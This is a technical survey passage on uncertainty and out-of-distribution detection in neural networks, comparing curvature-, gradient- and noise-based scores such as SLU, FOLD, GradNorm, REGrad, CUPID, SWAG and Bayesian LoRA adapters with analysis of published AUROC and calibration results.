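The score that SLU approximates is also the variance of a prediction under a Gaussian posterior that has the same spread in every flat direction and none in the others. The flat directions make up the null space of the Fisher matrix, and the posterior's covariance is I − P, where P projects onto the directions with nonzero curvature.

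This posterior follows from the Laplace approximation if we assume the training labels contain no noise. In the shop with two training baskets, (1, 1) and (2, 2), the eigenvalues of H were 10 and 0 when the noise variance was 1. With a noise variance of σ², the first becomes 10/σ². As σ² approaches zero, so does the variance in that direction, 1/(10/σ² + 1), while the variance in the flat direction stays at 1.

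The null-space posterior's predictive variances are then 0 for the baskets (1, 1) and (3, 3), 0.5 for a single apple and 2 for (1, −1). This corrects the ranking from the ordinary Laplace posterior, which, with noisy labels, gave (3, 3) a larger variance than a single apple even though the data provide much more information about the cost of (3, 3).

But it treats any direction with curvature as fully known. A direction that one training example barely constrains gets the same zero variance as one that a million examples determine. In the shop example, adding a basket with 1.01 apples and 1 pear would determine both prices exactly, and every error bar would shrink to zero. With real, noisy prices, that basket would provide almost no information about the difference between the apple and pear prices.

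SLU's compressed vectors are enough to compute the variance of a prediction, but not to sample networks from the posterior. To sample a network, we can start with a random change to the weights and remove every part of it that affects the predictions on the training data. The full dataset is too large to process at once, so we can remove the parts that affect one batch, then the next, and cycle through the batches until there is almost nothing left to remove. Adding the remaining change to the original weights gives a network that, to first order, makes the same predictions as the original on all the training data.

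### How many directions count as flat

An exact null space would make the cutoff easy to choose, but having many weights does not guarantee that one exists. The number of curved directions can be as high as the number of training examples times the number of outputs. That limit is 600,000 for Miani and colleagues' smallest network, which was trained on MNIST and has 15,910 weights. Their CIFAR-10 network has 272,378 weights and a limit of 500,000. Their largest, a transformer trained on ImageNet, has about 197 million weights and a limit of more than a billion. Symmetries and unused inputs still create some exactly flat directions, but most of the directions these methods treat as flat may be only nearly flat.

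The eigenvalues have no obvious cutoff between steep and flat directions either. Miani and colleagues found that they fall roughly exponentially, from a few large ones to a long tail near zero. In practice, the cutoff depends on available memory. SCOD subtracted 12 directions for the whole CIFAR-10 DenseNet, and SLU subtracted 45 for the MNIST network and 30 for the ImageNet transformer. A direction therefore counts as flat if it is not among the steepest few dozen.

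Subtracting only the few steepest directions can remove much of a familiar input's gradient if gradients are concentrated there, as earlier studies cited by Miani and colleagues found. But subtracting too few leaves in directions that the data determine, so the score overstates the uncertainty, while subtracting too many removes some of the directions the score is meant to measure. In a small test by Madras and colleagues, with one input and one output, subtracting two eigenvectors gave an AUROC above 0.9, and subtracting ten worked best.

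Researchers working with larger networks have usually been far from subtracting too many directions. Sharma and colleagues found that using more eigenvectors improved the detection of unusual rotated digits, though each addition helped less than the last. The prior variance, which sets SCOD's gradual cutoff, hardly mattered unless it was very small. This makes sense because SCOD keeps only the directions with the largest eigenvalues, and it subtracts almost all of the component along each one.

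### Results with the same memory

Miani and colleagues compared the methods under a memory limit of three numbers per weight. With this limit, local ensembles and SCOD could keep only three eigenvectors, while SLU could keep between 30 and 132. The table shows each method's AUROC. Diagonal Laplace gives each weight its own variance and ignores interactions between weights. The deep ensemble measures disagreement among three separately trained networks.

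| Familiar → unfamiliar | SLU | Local ensembles | SCOD | Diagonal Laplace | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits → clothing | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Digits → Japanese characters | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Clothing → digits | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
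| Faces → food | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Faces → faces with glasses, mustaches or beards | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The first two columns are the best evidence that subtracting steep directions helps. Both scores use the same networks and nearly the same formula, and they differ mainly in how many directions they subtract. SLU did better in five of the seven rows, often by a wide margin. When local ensembles could keep ten eigenvectors instead of three, their result for clothing and digits rose from 0.80 to 0.88.

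But a higher rank did not help on CIFAR-100, where every method was close to guessing. Miani and colleagues left out the softmax baseline because it doesn't apply to their face network, which predicts many attributes at once. That baseline reached 0.88 on CIFAR-10's near-OOD data in the OpenOOD benchmark. Linearized Laplace reached 0.84 on CIFAR-100 in Roy and colleagues' tests, with a ResNet of about the same size. So the 0.54 may be due more to how Miani and colleagues turned the curvature into a score than to the limits of curvature itself.

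Miani and colleagues trained the ImageNet transformer, which had 197 million weights, without ten of the classes. SLU's AUROC was 0.83 for volcanoes, 0.70 for parachutes, 0.69 for triceratops, 0.64 for flamingos, 0.63 for lighters, 0.57 for castles, 0.56 for pineapples and 0.37 for odometers, an average of 0.62. They don't report scores for the other two classes, menus and carbonara, because no method reached 0.5 on them. Including those scores would lower SLU's average to less than 0.60. The results come from a single trained network, so some of the differences between classes could be chance.

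They filtered the corrupted CIFAR-10 images the same way, keeping 14 of the 19 corruption types. SLU averaged 0.57 on those 14.

### How a detector can do worse than guessing

An AUROC of 0.26 means that a random picture of clothing scored lower than a random digit about 74% of the time. The score distinguished the two kinds of image but ranked them the wrong way round. More memory barely helped, since SLU with 150 directions reached only 0.28.

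Miani and colleagues don't explain this, but it may follow from the formula. The score is the squared length of the gradient minus the part in steep directions, so an input with a short gradient gets a low score however unfamiliar it is. The lookup-table networks that Wen and colleagues studied are an extreme case because their gradient is zero for every input they had not memorized.

The MNIST network has 20 hidden units with the tanh activation function, which levels off near −1 and 1. For a single unit with output tanh(wx) and w = 1, the derivative with respect to w is 0.42 at x = 1 but only 0.03 at x = 3. Pictures of clothing have many more bright pixels than digits, which could push the hidden units onto the level parts of the curve and make the gradient smaller.

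Suppose a familiar input has a gradient of length 0.42 and an unfamiliar one has a gradient of length 0.03. Even if steep directions account for 90% of the familiar gradient's squared length and none of the unfamiliar one's, the familiar input still scores about 20 times higher (0.018 versus 0.0009).

The same effect would help SLU in the reverse test, where a network trained on clothing is given digits. That network also uses tanh, and digits are darker than clothing, so they may produce longer gradients. Some of SLU's 0.94 in that test could therefore come from brightness, but not all of it, because subtracting more directions raised the result from 0.80.

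Diagonal Laplace may avoid the failure because it keeps some information about every weight. The corner pixels are black in the digit images, so the weights attached to them never affect the training loss and keep the full variance of the prior. A clothing image with bright pixels near the edge can then get a high score even if its gradient is short. SLU uses only 45 steep directions, so it gives most of the well-determined weights nearly the same freedom as these unused ones, and the well-determined weights can dominate the score. But ignoring interactions between weights also hurts Diagonal Laplace, which did worse than SLU in every row of the table for the networks trained on clothing, CIFAR-10 and faces, and on all eight reported ImageNet classes.

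SCOD doesn't always fail this way. When Sharma and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and tested it on the other digits and on clothing, SCOD's AUROC was 0.963, slightly above the 0.958 of softmax entropy. Their network used ReLU units, which don't level off for large inputs, and they kept 100 eigenvectors instead of three. They also weighted the gradients by the predicted probabilities, a step that Miani and colleagues omit from their description of SCOD's score. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 0.963 and 0.27.

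Dividing the score by the squared length of the gradient would remove the effect of short gradients. In the tanh example, this gives shares of 10% for the familiar input and 100% for the unfamiliar one, which is the right order. The division would help less when a detector subtracts so few directions that the share is close to 100% for every input. None of the three papers compares its score with this share or with the length of the gradient alone. Those comparisons would show how much of each result comes from the flat directions.

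## Curvature of the loss at a single input

A simpler score ignores the training data and measures only the curvature of the loss on the new input. This would identify unfamiliar inputs if the curvature were reliably higher on them. The Laplace approximation gives no general reason to expect that, but experiments with image classifiers have found higher curvature on unfamiliar inputs on average.

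FOLD, an OOD detector from June 2026, is based on this difference. Its developers first measured it in ordinary networks, then built a score from a version of the curvature that takes little compute.

### Measurements on four benchmarks

FOLD used networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. It kept the weights fixed and computed the Hessian of the loss on familiar, near-OOD and far-OOD images.

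For CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue was 203 on familiar images, 1,228 on near-OOD images and 3,417 on far-OOD images. The increase was smaller for ImageNet-1K, where the three values were 702, 1,170 and 1,972.

The team also measured curvature with respect to the features entering the last layer. This takes much less computation because a network has far fewer features than weights. The table gives the trace of this feature Hessian.

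| Training data | Familiar | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 1.18 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.55 | 1.39 | 1.26 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.48 | 1.14 | 1.42 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.65 | 1.08 | 1.50 |

Unfamiliar images had higher average curvature than familiar ones in every row. For CIFAR-100, however, the trace was lower on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones, although the FOLD paper describes the curvature as rising steadily from familiar to near-OOD to far-OOD images.

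A higher average also doesn't guarantee good detection, because a minority of images with very high curvature can raise the average while many others have curvature as low as that of familiar images. On CIFAR-10, the average trace was about seven times as high for near-OOD images as for familiar ones, but using the trace as a score gave an AUROC of only 0.897.

### The label of an unfamiliar input

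A loss normally needs a correct label, and a picture of a bottle has none in a classifier trained on airplanes and birds. For the feature Hessian, this turns out not to matter. If z holds the raw class scores, the cross-entropy for label y is

log Σ exp(zₖ) − z_y

The label appears only in the second term, which is linear in the raw scores. The last layer computes those scores as a linear function of the features, so the term's second derivative with respect to the features is zero. The feature Hessian is therefore the same for every label.

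The label can affect the Hessian with respect to all the weights, because the raw scores are not linear in the weights of earlier layers. This nonlinearity adds a term that multiplies the second derivatives of the scores by p − y, where p holds the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the label and 0 for the other classes. The difference p − y is close to zero when the label is the network's own confident prediction, but usually not when the label is random.

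FOLD's theoretical analysis avoids choosing a label by using only log Σ exp(zₖ), known as the energy, as its loss. The appendix describes the software that estimated the eigenvalues and traces but doesn't specify which labels were used for the OOD images. This makes the eigenvalues for the full set of weights harder to interpret than the feature traces.

### Why the curvature follows confidence

Let h be the features and W the last layer's weight matrix, so that z = Wh. The first derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the raw scores is p − y. Differentiating again gives diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. By the chain rule, the feature Hessian is

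Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

W is the same for every input, so the feature Hessian differs between inputs only because their predicted probabilities differ. For two classes, its trace is p(1 − p) times the squared distance between the two classes' weight vectors. That distance is constant, and p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2 and falls as either class becomes more likely. The trace therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the softmax baseline and has the same AUROC.

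When the network is very confident, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the loss is almost flat on an unfamiliar input that the network confidently misclassifies. For example, Valdenegro-Toro's digit classifier confidently classified some images of clothes as digits.

The opposite error is also possible, because a familiar image that is ambiguous between two classes has high curvature even if the network has nothing left to learn about it.

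With more than two classes, the trace also depends on which classes the network can't decide between. It equals

Σ pₖ‖wₖ − w̄‖²

where wₖ is the weight vector for class k and w̄ is the average of these vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Suppose the weight vectors for cats and dogs are 1 apart, and those for cats and trucks are 2 apart. An even split between cat and dog has a curvature of 0.25, while an even split between cat and truck has a curvature of 1. The softmax baseline would give both images the same score. The curvature could be more informative if familiar images are usually ambiguous between similar classes and unfamiliar ones between dissimilar classes.

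The FOLD paper proves that unfamiliar inputs have a higher expected feature curvature than familiar ones in a simplified problem with two classes. The features of each familiar class form a Gaussian cloud, and the clouds are centered on opposite sides of the classifier's decision boundary. The unfamiliar clouds have the same shape, but their centers are rotated and moved closer or farther away. The proof requires the unfamiliar centers to be no farther from the decision boundary than the familiar ones.

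This condition amounts to assuming that the network is less confident about unfamiliar inputs. If the clouds instead move three times as far out without rotating, a raw score of 4 at the center of a familiar cloud becomes 12. The network is then more confident about the unfamiliar inputs, and p(1 − p) at the center falls from 0.018 to 0.000006.

### How FOLD adjusts the features

The raw scores grow with the length of the feature vector, so an unfamiliar image can produce a confident prediction just by having long features. FOLD reduces this effect by dividing the features by a power of their length:

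h̃ = h / ‖h‖^α

It then computes new probabilities from h̃, and its score is the trace of the Hessian with respect to h̃. The features are unchanged if α is 0 and all have length 1 if α is 1.

For example, suppose a familiar image has features of length 10 and two raw scores that differ by 4, while an unfamiliar image has features of length 40 and raw scores that differ by 6. Without the adjustment, p(1 − p) is 0.018 for the familiar image and 0.002 for the unfamiliar one, so the detector wrongly scores the familiar image higher. With α = 1, the differences shrink to 0.4 and 0.15, and p(1 − p) becomes 0.240 and 0.249. The unfamiliar image now scores slightly higher because its raw scores differ less relative to the length of its features.

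The best α was close to 1 for CIFAR-10 but about 0.2 for ImageNet, where the length of the features is more informative. FOLD sets α using a separate set of unfamiliar images.

A variant called AutoFOLD needs only familiar images. It simulates unfamiliar images by deleting the raw score of the correct class, then picks the α that best separates the altered predictions from the originals. The table gives the AUROC of both versions and some other detectors. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training examples in feature space, and ASH removes small features and simplifies the rest.

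| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.874 | 0.816 |
| Energy score | 0.900 | 0.802 | 0.875 | 0.840 |
| KNN | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.826 |
| ASH | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.893 | 0.887 |
| FOLD | 0.925 | 0.819 | 0.887 | 0.857 |
| AutoFOLD | 0.925 | 0.798 | 0.884 | 0.844 |

FOLD beat the baseline on all four benchmarks. It took about as long as an ordinary prediction, which is a large practical advantage over SCOD and local ensembles. FOLD had the highest average in the table, 0.872, although ASH was better on both versions of ImageNet. AutoFOLD's average was 0.862, the same as KNN's, so some of FOLD's advantage came from having unfamiliar images to tune on.

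On ImageNet-1K, FOLD improved on the baseline mostly for far-OOD images, where the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.906. For near-OOD images, it rose from 0.760 to 0.784.

### What the curvature adds to normalization

FOLD normalizes the features and replaces the softmax probability with curvature. The team also applied the normalization to the softmax baseline, so readers can see how much each change contributed.

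| Features | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, FOLD | ImageNet-200, baseline | ImageNet-200, FOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not normalized | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.878 |
| Partly normalized | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.883 | 0.887 |
| Fully normalized | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.877 | 0.622 |

On CIFAR-10, curvature without normalization was no better than the softmax baseline. Full normalization raised FOLD's AUROC by 0.027, but it also raised the baseline's by 0.022. With the same normalization, curvature beat the baseline by only about 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and slightly less on ImageNet-200. Most of FOLD's improvement on CIFAR-10 therefore came from normalization.

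Full normalization made FOLD much worse on ImageNet-200. The team attributes this to losing the information in the features' length. But the baseline lost the same information and still scored 0.877, so there must be another reason. Features of length 1 may produce nearly equal probabilities for all 200 classes. In that case, raising one probability from 0.005 to 0.006 increases the baseline's confidence by a fifth but changes Σp(1 − p) by about one part in a million. The feature curvature would then depend mostly on differences between the class weight vectors that have little to do with whether the input is familiar.

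Another comparison shows how much the class weights help. The team replaced the feature Hessian with the Hessian with respect to the raw scores, whose trace is Σp(1 − p). The AUROC was practically unchanged on CIFAR-10, at 0.925, but fell from 0.819 to 0.813 on CIFAR-100, from 0.887 to 0.864 on ImageNet-200, and from 0.857 to 0.841 on ImageNet-1K. Knowing which classes the network confuses therefore seems useful when there are many classes.

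On ImageNet-1K, FOLD beat the ordinary softmax baseline by 0.042, and the version without the class weights achieved more than half of that gain. The ablation doesn't include a normalized softmax baseline for ImageNet-1K, so it's unclear how much curvature contributed.

### Gradient size and the choice of target

Other detectors use the first derivative of the loss instead of the second. According to *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022), Lee and AlRegib proposed in 2020 that unfamiliar inputs should have larger gradients because the network would have to change more to learn them. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, which instead treats inputs with small gradients as unfamiliar.

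Both methods compute the gradient as if the correct answer gave every class equal probability. Lee and AlRegib expected an unfamiliar input to require new features, whereas Huang and colleagues expected a confident prediction to need a larger change to make all classes equally probable.

The last layer shows how much the target matters. If the target probabilities are t, the gradient with respect to this layer's weights is (p − t)hᵀ, and the sum of its entries' absolute values is

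‖h‖₁ × Σ|pₖ − tₖ|

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the features' absolute values. GradNorm uses this formula with tₖ = 1/C for each of the C classes. The second factor is then the distance between the network's prediction and an even split, so it grows with confidence. If the target is instead the network's top class, the second factor is twice the probability of all the other classes, and it shrinks with confidence.

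The table shows the second factor for both targets in a classifier with two classes, along with p(1 − p).

| Probability of the top class | Even target | Top class as target | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0099 |

Huang and colleagues confirmed that the direction reverses on ImageNet. The reversal also helps explain a puzzle in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024), which uses larger gradients as a sign of lower accuracy and says it is unclear why GradNorm's gradients should be smaller on unfamiliar data. The two methods use different targets, so their gradients measure different things.

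GradNorm worked well in Huang and colleagues' main test, which used a large ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K and four sets of unfamiliar photographs. Its AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.827 for the energy score and 0.793 for the softmax baseline. When GradNorm was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 55% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 71% for the energy score.

Gradients from the last layer were the most useful. Using all the weights reduced the AUROC to 0.811, and using only the first block of layers reduced it to 0.764. This is surprising if the gradient measures how much the network would have to change its features, because the earlier layers compute those features.

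### Gradients without the backward pass

Igoe and colleagues asked whether gradients add anything beyond the two factors in the formula, which can be computed without a backward pass. They introduced ExGrad, which computes the gradient once for each possible label and averages the gradients' lengths, weighting each by the probability the network gives that label. For the last layer, this average equals 2‖h‖₁Σp(1 − p), so ExGrad has the same confidence term, Σp(1 − p), as the curvature.

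If the lengths are squared before averaging, the result is exactly the trace of the input's Fisher matrix. Igoe and colleagues tested this score on six pairs of small datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.921 with all the weights and 0.919 with only the last layer. Σp(1 − p), which can be calculated from the output alone, reached 0.933, so measuring the curvature over the whole network was less useful here.

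The next table compares several scores on these small datasets and on the four ImageNet-1K tests.

| Score | Small datasets | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Σp(1 − p) | 0.933 | 0.799 |
| ExGrad, last layer | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| Distance from an even split | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| GradNorm, last layer | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| ‖h‖₁ × energy score | 0.896 | 0.879 |

Using the size of the features hurt performance on the small datasets but helped on ImageNet, where multiplying it by the energy score beat GradNorm without computing a gradient. GradNorm multiplies a measure of feature size by a measure of prediction confidence, and Huang and colleagues had found that both tended to be higher for familiar images.

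Familiar images have a larger ‖h‖₁ but a smaller Σp(1 − p), and these differences partly cancel in ExGrad. Igoe and colleagues suggest that ExGrad may do poorly on ImageNet because of the large number of classes, but this cancellation could also explain the result.

The same problem affects curvature with respect to the last layer's weights, whose trace is ‖h‖² × Σp(1 − p). FOLD measures curvature with respect to the features instead, so ‖h‖² does not multiply its score. *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) also reports higher Fisher traces on unfamiliar inputs and analyzes the limitations of multiplying feature size by output uncertainty. Its final detector is constructed differently, so it adds the two signals.

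Igoe and colleagues also tested Lee and AlRegib's explanation. They computed gradients for the new input together with one familiar example from each class, so that a change in the weights would have to fit all of them. If the gradient measured the need for new features, gradients from the whole network should have worked better than those from the last layer alone. Instead, the AUROC was 0.787 for the whole network and 0.925 for the last layer.

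### A theoretical argument for gradients

Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, argue that gradients can measure epistemic uncertainty without access to the training data. They assume a sufficiently flexible network and unlimited data around each familiar input. Under these conditions, they say, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is zero for familiar inputs but often nonzero for unfamiliar ones.

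Training on an input does not, in general, make the gradient of the network's output small there. In the fruit shop, the prediction gradient for a basket of one apple and one pear is still (1, 1) after training on a million such baskets. The argument is more plausible for a classifier that gives the correct class a probability close to 1, because the gradient of that class's log probability is then close to zero. But the gradient is just as small when a network is equally confident about an unfamiliar input.

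Wang and Ji also argue that, with enough data, adding equal random noise to all the weights approximates the posterior. The fruit shop is again a counterexample, because its posterior never narrows along the valley floor. Their proof assumes that no direction is exactly flat. Even under that assumption, they expect a good approximation only when the number of training examples is much larger than the square of the number of weights. A network with ten million weights would need far more than a hundred trillion examples.

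Their detector, REGrad, weights each class's squared gradient by the square root of its probability, which gives unlikely classes more influence than ExGrad does. For example, a class with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.01. The full method also gives later layers more weight and averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input.

The table gives the AUROC for four of their tests. Of the four scores, only Laplace uses the training data.

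| Familiar → unfamiliar | Entropy | ExGrad | Laplace | REGrad, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits → clothing | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.919 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 → house numbers | 0.534 | 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-100 → scenes | 0.423 | 0.769 | 0.765 | 0.791 |

REGrad had the best result in each of these rows. Its largest gains were on CIFAR-100, where entropy did about as well as guessing or worse. This network's confidence seems to have been unusually uninformative, since the softmax baseline reached 0.784 on house numbers in the OpenOOD results that the FOLD team reports for CIFAR-100. But ExGrad did much better than entropy on the same network, so the network's gradients must have contained useful information beyond confidence.

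Wang and Ji report an AUROC of only 0.107 for GradNorm on both house-number tests. They treated a large gradient as a sign of uncertainty, although in GradNorm it indicates familiarity. Reversing the score gives 0.893 on both, slightly better than REGrad's 0.881 for the CIFAR-100 network. GradNorm therefore performs much better than the published comparison suggests.

Much of REGrad's improvement over ExGrad came from averaging over noisy copies of the input. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the new class weights raised AUROC from 0.889 to 0.896, the layer weights raised it to 0.903, and the averaging raised it to 0.923.

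REGrad also did well at choosing new training examples. Networks trained on its selections averaged 48.8% accuracy across four datasets, compared with 47.1% for ExGrad and 46.0% for entropy. This is somewhat better evidence that the score identifies inputs worth learning from, though the comparison did not include random selection.

### Learning which features can change

*CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) combines sensitivity with information from the training data. It adds a small network to a trained classifier, whose weights stay fixed. The network learns to change the features of training images as much as possible while leaving the classifier's predictions almost the same. The score for a new image is how much the prediction changes when the network alters the image's features.

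For a small alteration, the change in the prediction is approximately

(gradient with respect to the features) · (change in the features)

An input can therefore score highly because the classifier is sensitive to its features or because CUPID changes them by a large amount. Xu and Fan suggest that the classifier is often highly sensitive to the features of misclassified familiar images, while CUPID changes the features of unfamiliar images by an unusually large amount.

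CUPID is more like local ensembles than like GradNorm. CUPID and local ensembles both find changes (to the features in CUPID, to the weights in local ensembles) that preserve predictions on the training data, then measure how those changes affect a new input. CUPID's score can therefore depend on which changes preserve the training predictions, unlike the curvature of the loss at a single input.

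Xu and Fan tested it with a classifier that detects glaucoma in photographs of the retina. The unfamiliar images came from two other glaucoma datasets, PAPILA and ACRIMA, and from CIFAR-10. They also trained a second output to predict aleatoric uncertainty. The comparison included MC dropout, which measures how predictions vary when the network randomly switches off some of its units.

| Score | PAPILA | ACRIMA | CIFAR-10 |
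|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID, epistemic | 0.877 | 0.978 | 0.898 |
| CUPID, aleatoric | 0.379 | 0.717 | 0.983 |
| MC dropout | 0.733 | 0.869 | 0.887 |

The epistemic score was much better on the two medical datasets, the harder and more realistic cases. Training the classifier's add-on to make large feature changes helped on PAPILA, where the AUROC was 0.839 without that part of the objective. But the aleatoric score was better at recognizing CIFAR-10 images, even though everyday objects are outside what a glaucoma classifier has learned. The two scores therefore separate the two kinds of uncertainty less cleanly than their names suggest.

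The best score for finding mistakes also varied by dataset. On glaucoma images, the aleatoric score had an AUROC of 0.870 and the epistemic score 0.769, but on a skin disease dataset the epistemic score did better, with 0.855 against 0.769. Xu and Fan's comparisons do not include the softmax baseline, so we can't tell from them how much CUPID improves on the classifier's own confidence.

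## Disagreement under random changes to the weights

CUPID trains an extra network to find changes that leave predictions on familiar inputs unchanged. A simpler method is to change a network's weights at random several times, run the same input through each altered version, and measure how much the outputs differ. This method needs no Hessian or gradients, and it works for networks that don't output probabilities. Researchers have used it on language models and robot controllers with billions of weights. How much the disagreement reveals about the training data depends on how the random changes are distributed.

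### Equal noise and posterior-shaped noise

Suppose the random change d has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. To first order, it changes the prediction by gᵀd, where g is the prediction gradient. The variance of the prediction is then

E[(gᵀd)²] = gᵀE[ddᵀ]g = gᵀΣg

where E is the average over the random changes. If every weight gets independent noise with standard deviation s, Σ is s²I and the variance is s²‖g‖². Nothing in this expression comes from the training loss. Two inputs with equally long gradients get the same score even if the data determine only one of the predictions, like the baskets (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the fruit shop.

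Noise drawn from the Laplace posterior gives the Laplace error bar, gᵀ(H + aI)⁻¹g, which depends on the training loss. Noise with the same variance, s² = 1/a, for every weight gives only the variance before training.

Training still affects the result of equal noise indirectly, because g depends on the trained weights. In a classifier, small equal noise shifts the predicted probabilities by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of ½s² times the trace of the input's Fisher matrix. That trace is a form of per-input curvature, so sampling with equal noise estimates a quantity that some gradient scores calculate directly. Like those scores, this method fails to flag unfamiliar inputs that the network classifies with high confidence.

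Larger noise can reach steep changes in the output that the gradient misses, but it also damages the network. If the changes in one output are Gaussian, a variance estimated from K networks has a sampling standard error of √(2/(K − 1)) times the true variance, or 71% of it for five networks and 47% for ten. Averaging over many outputs reduces this error only if their changes aren't strongly correlated.

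### Dropout and SWAG

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share p of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, continues to switch off units after training and compares the predictions from several passes. The remaining units are usually scaled up by 1/(1 − p) to compensate, so a weight w that carries a unit's output is effectively either 0 or w/(1 − p). This effective weight has a mean of w and a standard deviation of |w|√(p/(1 − p)), which is a third of the original weight's size when p is 0.1 and its full size when p is 0.5.

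Dropout noise therefore scales with the size of the weights, not the curvature of the loss. One advantage is that rescaling a ReLU network doesn't change the disagreement. But at a fixed p, adding a million training examples would narrow the spread only if it changed the weights. Training with dropout does favor weights whose predictions on the training data change little under the noise, so the data have some influence on the spread.

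A network trained without dropout has not been trained to work with some of its outputs switched off, and many language models have no dropout layers. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, switched off 1% of the outputs of a model's upper layers. Accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. With a different kind of noise added to the same layers, accuracy was 70.8%.

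SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian), which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, bases its random weight changes on how the weights vary during training. After ordinary training, it continues training with a fixed learning rate, saves the weights at intervals and fits a Gaussian to them. The Gaussian's covariance combines a separate variance for each weight with a low-rank part computed from the most recent saved weights.

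This noise arises because each batch gives a slightly different gradient, and each of those gradients is a combination of prediction gradients for training examples. The noise therefore doesn't move the weights in directions that change no training prediction, so the low-rank part has no variance where the Laplace posterior is widest. The separate variances add some variance in those directions, but only because they ignore correlations between weights. In a deep network, SWAG can still vary predictions for unfamiliar inputs, for the same reason that Laplace diffusion can.

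### Low-rank adapters

A posterior over all the weights of a large language model is too big to compute, so most Bayesian methods for these models cover only an adapter, a small set of weights added during fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

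Laplace-LoRA (Yang et al., 2024) is at the posterior-shaped end of the scale. It uses the covariance (F + λI)⁻¹, where F is the Fisher matrix for the adapter weights and λ is the prior precision. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that even this matrix is too large to store, so the method approximates it twice. The method also needs backpropagation for each new input. F covers only the fine-tuning data. The method treats the billions of original weights as exactly known, so it doesn't represent gaps in what the model learned before fine-tuning.

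Other adapters use simpler noise:

- BLoB learns a separate variance for each entry of A during fine-tuning. The training loss keeps the variance small where noise would do harm, but the method ignores correlations.
- *BaLoRA* (2026) makes the noise proportional to the size of each weight, as dropout does, and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the input.
- The method in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) randomly switches off some of the adapter's ranks.

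Training-free Bayesianization (TFB), described in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is closer to equal noise. It adds noise of the same size in all the directions the adapter can use, and searches for the largest size that changes the loss on a sample of training data by no more than about 0.3%. That size depends on the trace of the Hessian over those directions, so the training data determine the size of the noise, σ, but not its shape. Changing σ multiplies every input's first-order variance by the same number, which can improve calibration but not the AUROC.

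### What the adapters improve

Shi and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The table shows calibration error on Winogrande, a commonsense test the model was fine-tuned for, and on college chemistry questions after fine-tuning on elementary science.

| Adapter | Winogrande | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.138 | 0.325 |
| TFB | 0.100 | 0.146 |
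| BLoB | 0.043 | 0.167 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.035 | 0.145 |

Posterior-shaped noise did much better than TFB's equal noise on the familiar task but no better on chemistry, where gaps in the training data should matter more. Shi and colleagues also tried three shapes of noise around the same trained weights. All three reduced calibration error on a smaller version of Winogrande, from 0.154 to between 0.082 and 0.104, so adding noise mattered more than its exact shape.

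Temperature scaling, an even simpler correction, may do as well. It divides a model's raw scores by one number, chosen on validation data. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, tested it on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and found it competitive with BLoB and TFB on a common science test. They point out that fine-tuning adds little on many of these tests. On one, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the Bayesian methods were mostly correcting confidence on questions the model could already answer correctly.

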